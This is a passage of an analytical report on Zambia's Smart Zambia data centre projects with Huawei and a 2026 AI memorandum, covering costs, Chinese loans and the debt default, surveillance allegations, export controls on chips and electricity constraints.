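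The money paid for a training centre and three data centres. The main data centre, at ZICTA's offices in Lusaka, covers about 450 square metres and has 72 cabinets, two diesel generators and underground fuel tanks. The other two are backup sites in the Roma area of Lusaka and in Kitwe, in the mining region to the north. If each cabinet drew 5 kW, which is typical for ordinary servers, the main site would need 360 kW. That is about one-fifteenth of the power planned for Kasi's first hall, and a handful of the densest AI racks would use as much.

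Many reports give the cost as $75 million, including ITWeb Africa's *Zambia's US$75m datacentre commercialisation project confirmed*, published during construction. AidData's figure is more reliable because it matches a numbered contract, though the higher one may include costs outside that contract. The Zambian press also reported a figure of $440 million. DatacenterDynamics' *Huawei's $75m Zambian data center readies for launch* attributed this to a mistake or miscommunication and suggested that the difference would pay for a computer assembly plant and other work. The $440 million figure is also close to the combined price of the first two phases, about $457 million, so some reporters may have given the cost of the whole programme as that of one building.

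Huawei handed over the first phase in February 2017. At the unveiling, the Chinese ambassador praised the company for finishing in less than two years, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia smartens up with new national data centre*. But AidData says the main data centre began operating in February 2019, and does not explain the two-year delay.

In *The China Question in Zambia's Digital Development*, a study for Georgetown University, Li reports that the public procurement authority approved the contract only after the government had signed it. The contract had no clear delivery timetable. Finance ministry staff told Li that they thought Huawei's prices were inflated but could not challenge a project the president wanted. They cited an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $208 each. One official believed that Zamtel, the state telecoms company, could have done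 the work for much less. Li's account relies on interviews, and officials had an interest in blaming their superiors, but the late approval was irregular whether or not the price was fair.

### The second phase and the default

For the much bigger second phase, China Eximbank agreed in December 2017 to lend $333.2 million, 85 per cent of a $392 million contract with Huawei, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $333.2 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase II*. Huawei was to lay thousands of kilometres of fibre, including a 2,700 km extension of the national backbone. Li writes that the plans also included another national data centre.

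The government wanted ZESCO, the state electricity company, to take on the loan. ZESCO, which already had a fibre network, refused. Mbita Chitala, then its chairman, later wrote a book alleging that the deal was corrupt. Those allegations remain unproven, but Chitala also made technical objections that engineers could check. By ZESCO's analysis, all but four of the proposed backbone links duplicated its own, and the Smart Zambia Institute had estimated the quantities of equipment without surveying the sites. Chitala also wrote that Zambia had released more than $60 million as its share of the cost, and that no work had resulted.

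A proper feasibility study could have caught the duplicated links and the missing surveys before the government signed. This is a good reason to welcome the study Chinyama described in 2026, provided someone independent of Huawei checks it and the government publishes the results.

Zambia stopped paying its foreign bondholders in November 2020, becoming the first African country to default during the pandemic. It had borrowed heavily under President Edgar Lungu, including about $2 billion a year from Chinese lenders between 2016 and 2018 (Sickell, Escobar and Pandey, 2026, *Zambia Chinese Development Finance, 2000-2023*). Hakainde Hichilema replaced Lungu in 2021 and ordered a review of the debt.

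In July 2022 Zambia's cabinet cancelled about $1.6 billion of Chinese loans that banks had approved but not yet paid out. Global Construction Review's *Zambia cancels $1.6bn in Chinese loans as it struggles with debt* lists Smart Zambia's second phase among the 14 projects affected. China Eximbank had not released any of the $333.2 million by then, so Zambia avoided most of the debt, though it had already paid the bank a $1.67 million fee. The cancellation did not affect the first phase because Huawei had finished it and Zambia had spent the loan.

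The cancellation left the government without the second national data centre it had planned. The 2026 memorandum may partly revive that plan, with AI added and the loan replaced by unspecified co-investment.

### The dispute over Huawei

Critics say that relying on Huawei would make Zambia dependent on a single supplier and add to its debt, and that the Chinese government could obtain its data. They also say Huawei has already helped Zambian officials spy on their opponents. These claims need different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

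Li found that Zambia's digital sector relies heavily on Chinese technology, experts, firms and standards. Chinese lenders committed about $962 million to ten technology and telecoms projects there between 2000 and 2024. The Chinese companies compete with one another, and Li heard repeated complaints that Huawei, ZTE and StarTimes were lobbying ministries to reopen one another's contracts. But a new supplier may still have to work with the equipment the previous one installed.

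AI could increase this dependence. Huawei's Ascend AI chips run on its own software, and developers often have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips. If ministries built their services around Huawei's cloud and trained their staff on its products, changing supplier would mean rewriting software and retraining people. Buying everything from Nvidia and Microsoft would create a similar problem. With either set of suppliers, Zambia could reduce its dependence by insisting on common file formats, keeping copies of its software and data, and writing the cost of leaving into the contract.

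The memorandum does not appear to include a loan. Sickell and colleagues count no new Chinese loans to Zambia since 2019, but the country still owed Chinese lenders about $7 billion at the end of 2024, or 28 per cent of its annual economic output. In 2023 its official creditors agreed to cut interest rates to 1 per cent for 14 years and suspend repayments of principal until June 2026, the month after the memorandum was signed in Lusaka.

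A project the size of the first phase would add about 1 per cent to Zambia's debt to China, which would not by itself cause another default. The bigger worry is that Zambia could borrow again without checking whether it needs the project, as it nearly did with the second phase. Co-investment would avoid new public debt only if Huawei put in its own money and Zambia paid its share from the budget, without guaranteeing anyone else's loan.

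China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has denied that the law could force it to build secret access into its equipment, citing a legal opinion. Many Western governments do not accept this assurance, since a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting such an order in court. The US CLOUD Act also lets US authorities obtain data held abroad, but normally only with a judge's warrant.

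As with an American provider, the risk depends on who runs the computers. It would be small if Zambian staff ran Huawei's machines, controlled remote maintenance and held the encryption keys, and much larger if Huawei ran the cloud service. Published details of who would hold the administrator passwords would therefore be better evidence of Zambia's exposure than any assurance about Chinese law.

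In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Zambian officials track bloggers who ran Koswe, a news site critical of Lungu. Unnamed Zambian security officials told the newspaper that Huawei staff got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, found their phone numbers and used another company's spyware to locate their phones. The police then made arrests near Solwezi, a mining town. The officials also said that Huawei employed about half of the 40 people at the new national data centre, where a government cybercrime squad worked. AidData quotes the article at length.

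Huawei called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its code of conduct barred employees from compromising users' data or privacy (Tredger, 2019, *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa*). Huawei's lawyer wrote to the newspaper to complain that the article misrepresented the company's legitimate business (Klein, *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*). The Zambian government's spokeswoman, Dora Siliya, called the report malicious.

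The allegations include dates and places and come from several sources, but the sources were anonymous and no court or independent inquiry appears to have tested their account. The allegations also do not support the claim about Beijing. SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents* reports that the newspaper said it had found no evidence of spying by or for the Chinese government in Africa. The newspaper also did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew what the technicians were allegedly doing.

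If the report was right, Zambians had more to fear from their own government, which was relying on outside expertise. Li found that a wider surveillance system planned under Smart Zambia stalled by 2019–2020 and never got beyond limited pilot areas. The risk continued after Lungu left office. In April 2025 the US embassy in Lusaka warned Americans that a new Zambian cyber law allowed sweeping interception of communications. The government replied that officials would need a court warrant. A national AI data centre would put more public records in one place, so safeguards such as warrants would matter whichever company built it.

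### Why Zambia chose Huawei again

Zambia's case for Huawei rests more on finance, training and the company's existing knowledge of the government's systems than on a proven low price. During his 2023 visit to Shenzhen, Hichilema called Huawei a "reliable partner" and praised its spending on research.

Chinese suppliers often bring financing. China Eximbank covered the whole cost of Smart Zambia's first phase, which a government short of cash would have struggled to pay upfront. But such loans usually require the borrower to buy from Chinese companies. Zambia may therefore get a cheap loan for an expensive product, and without competing bids it cannot easily tell whether the whole package is good value.

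Western finance has become harder to get. The United States cut its aid agency drastically in 2025, Switzerland is ending its programme in Zambia by 2028, and Britain is reducing its aid budget. In May 2026, the month of the memorandum, Zambia rejected an American offer of up to $2 billion in health grants. Sickell and colleagues report that Zambian officials said the offer depended on access to minerals. The scarcity of Western finance makes Zambia's decision easier to understand, though it does not make Huawei the best supplier.

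Zambia needs the training. One official told the Wall Street Journal in 2019 that Zambians had "nowhere near the expertise" of Huawei's staff. If enough of the 5,000 trainees learn to run servers and protect networks, Zambia will need fewer foreign technicians, but courses that cover only Huawei's products would still leave it dependent on the company.

At the signing, Musenge, the chief technology officer, said every government AI system must fit the national digital architecture, protect data sovereignty and be secure by design. *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Zambia and China opened talks in August on AI infrastructure, skills and locally adapted services, and that senior Zambian officials again set conditions on sovereignty. Because conditions in a speech don't bind a supplier, Zambia would have to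 write them into the contract, with tests that Huawei must pass before it gets paid.

Zambia would also need people who can enforce the contract. After the 2021 change of government, many new officials told Li that they knew little about Smart Zambia and had inherited poor records. Li cites a 2024 estimate that Hichilema's government had removed more than 300 civil servants, including 76 directors. Some of them knew the most about dealing with Chinese suppliers.

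### Whether Huawei could supply the chips

Huawei would probably have trouble supplying a large AI data centre in Zambia. In September 2026, four months after signing the memorandum, it shelved the international launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

US export controls are an important cause of the shortage because they restrict Huawei's access to the most advanced chip factories and manufacturing equipment. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published by Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published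 in November, reports that Huawei's flagship AI site, at Horinger in northern China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has up to 286 MW for AI computers, so the gap is partly due to the chips' lower efficiency.

A small order might still be possible. If Huawei supplied each of the 25 ministries with the equivalent of one eight-chip AI server, it would need 200 chips, about 1.3 per cent of the 15,488 in one of its new large clusters. At roughly the price of Nvidia's equivalent servers, they would cost about $12.5 million. They could run chatbots, translate documents and search government records, but could not train a leading AI model. Huawei could find 200 chips if it considered the project politically valuable, but an order for tens of thousands would compete with orders from its Chinese customers.

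The project also carries a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The department presumed that Huawei had designed or made the chips with US technology without the necessary licence. American officials would find it hard to punish a Zambian ministry directly, but banks, contractors and foreign lenders that do business in dollars might avoid the project.

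Zambia could ask for Nvidia chips instead. The United States has had Huawei on a trade blacklist since 2019, so an American supplier would need a licence to sell them through Huawei. The government could avoid this by buying the chips separately and hiring Huawei only for the building, power and cooling. Huawei is also promoting these services. *Huawei unveils a blueprint for sustainable AI data centres in Africa* (Huawei South Africa, 2026) describes the white paper it published in November 2026 on designing and building AI data centres in Africa.

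### Zambia's electricity shortages

Zambia gets more than four-fifths of its electricity from hydropower, which makes its supply vulnerable to drought. In 2024 low water levels led ZESCO to cut some customers off for up to 21 hours a day. ZambiaInvest (2026) still mentioned these planned cuts, known as load shedding, in an August 2026 review of the country's telecoms sector.

Chinese banks have financed much of Zambia's newer generating capacity, including $1.6 billion for the 750 MW Kafue Gorge Lower hydropower station. Large hydropower stations help in wet years, but a drought can cut the output of all the dams at once. Solar power would diversify the supply, though a data centre would need large batteries or another source at night.

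A small AI centre would add little to national electricity demand. The 200 chips in the example above would need about 0.4 MW if each used 2 kW, including its share of the server and network, or 0.6 MW with cooling at a PUE of 1.5. Keeping them running would be harder. If the grid failed for 12 hours a day, diesel generators would burn about 1,900 litres daily. At $1.20 a litre, the fuel would cost about $850,000 a year. Fuel for a 20 MW centre would cost 50 times as much, more than $42 million, so a feasibility study would have to establish a reliable power supply before recommending anything that large.

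### Events up to December 2026

Zambia's cooperation with China and Huawei continued after the general election in August. The turnover of officials after the 2021 election had disrupted the earlier projects, but Chinyama still headed the Smart Zambia Institute in November.

On 2 November Huawei and the institute launched a training programme in Lusaka for officials and technical staff. Its subjects included AI data centres, language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not say how many people took part or whether they count towards the 5,000. A week earlier, Mulungushi University opened what Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026) calls Africa's first Confucius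 Institute focused on AI. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres that usually teach language and culture.

Zambia has also joined a Chinese-led effort to shape international AI policy. Brilliant Habeenzu, the technology ministry's senior civil servant, said at a conference in China on 3 November that Zambia was a founding signatory of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed (Ding 2026, *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享*).

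The training is the only part of the memorandum that has visibly begun. Neither Zambia nor Huawei appears to have published a feasibility study, invited bids, chosen a site or signed a construction contract for the data centre. They may be working on the study privately, since six months is not long for a project of this kind.
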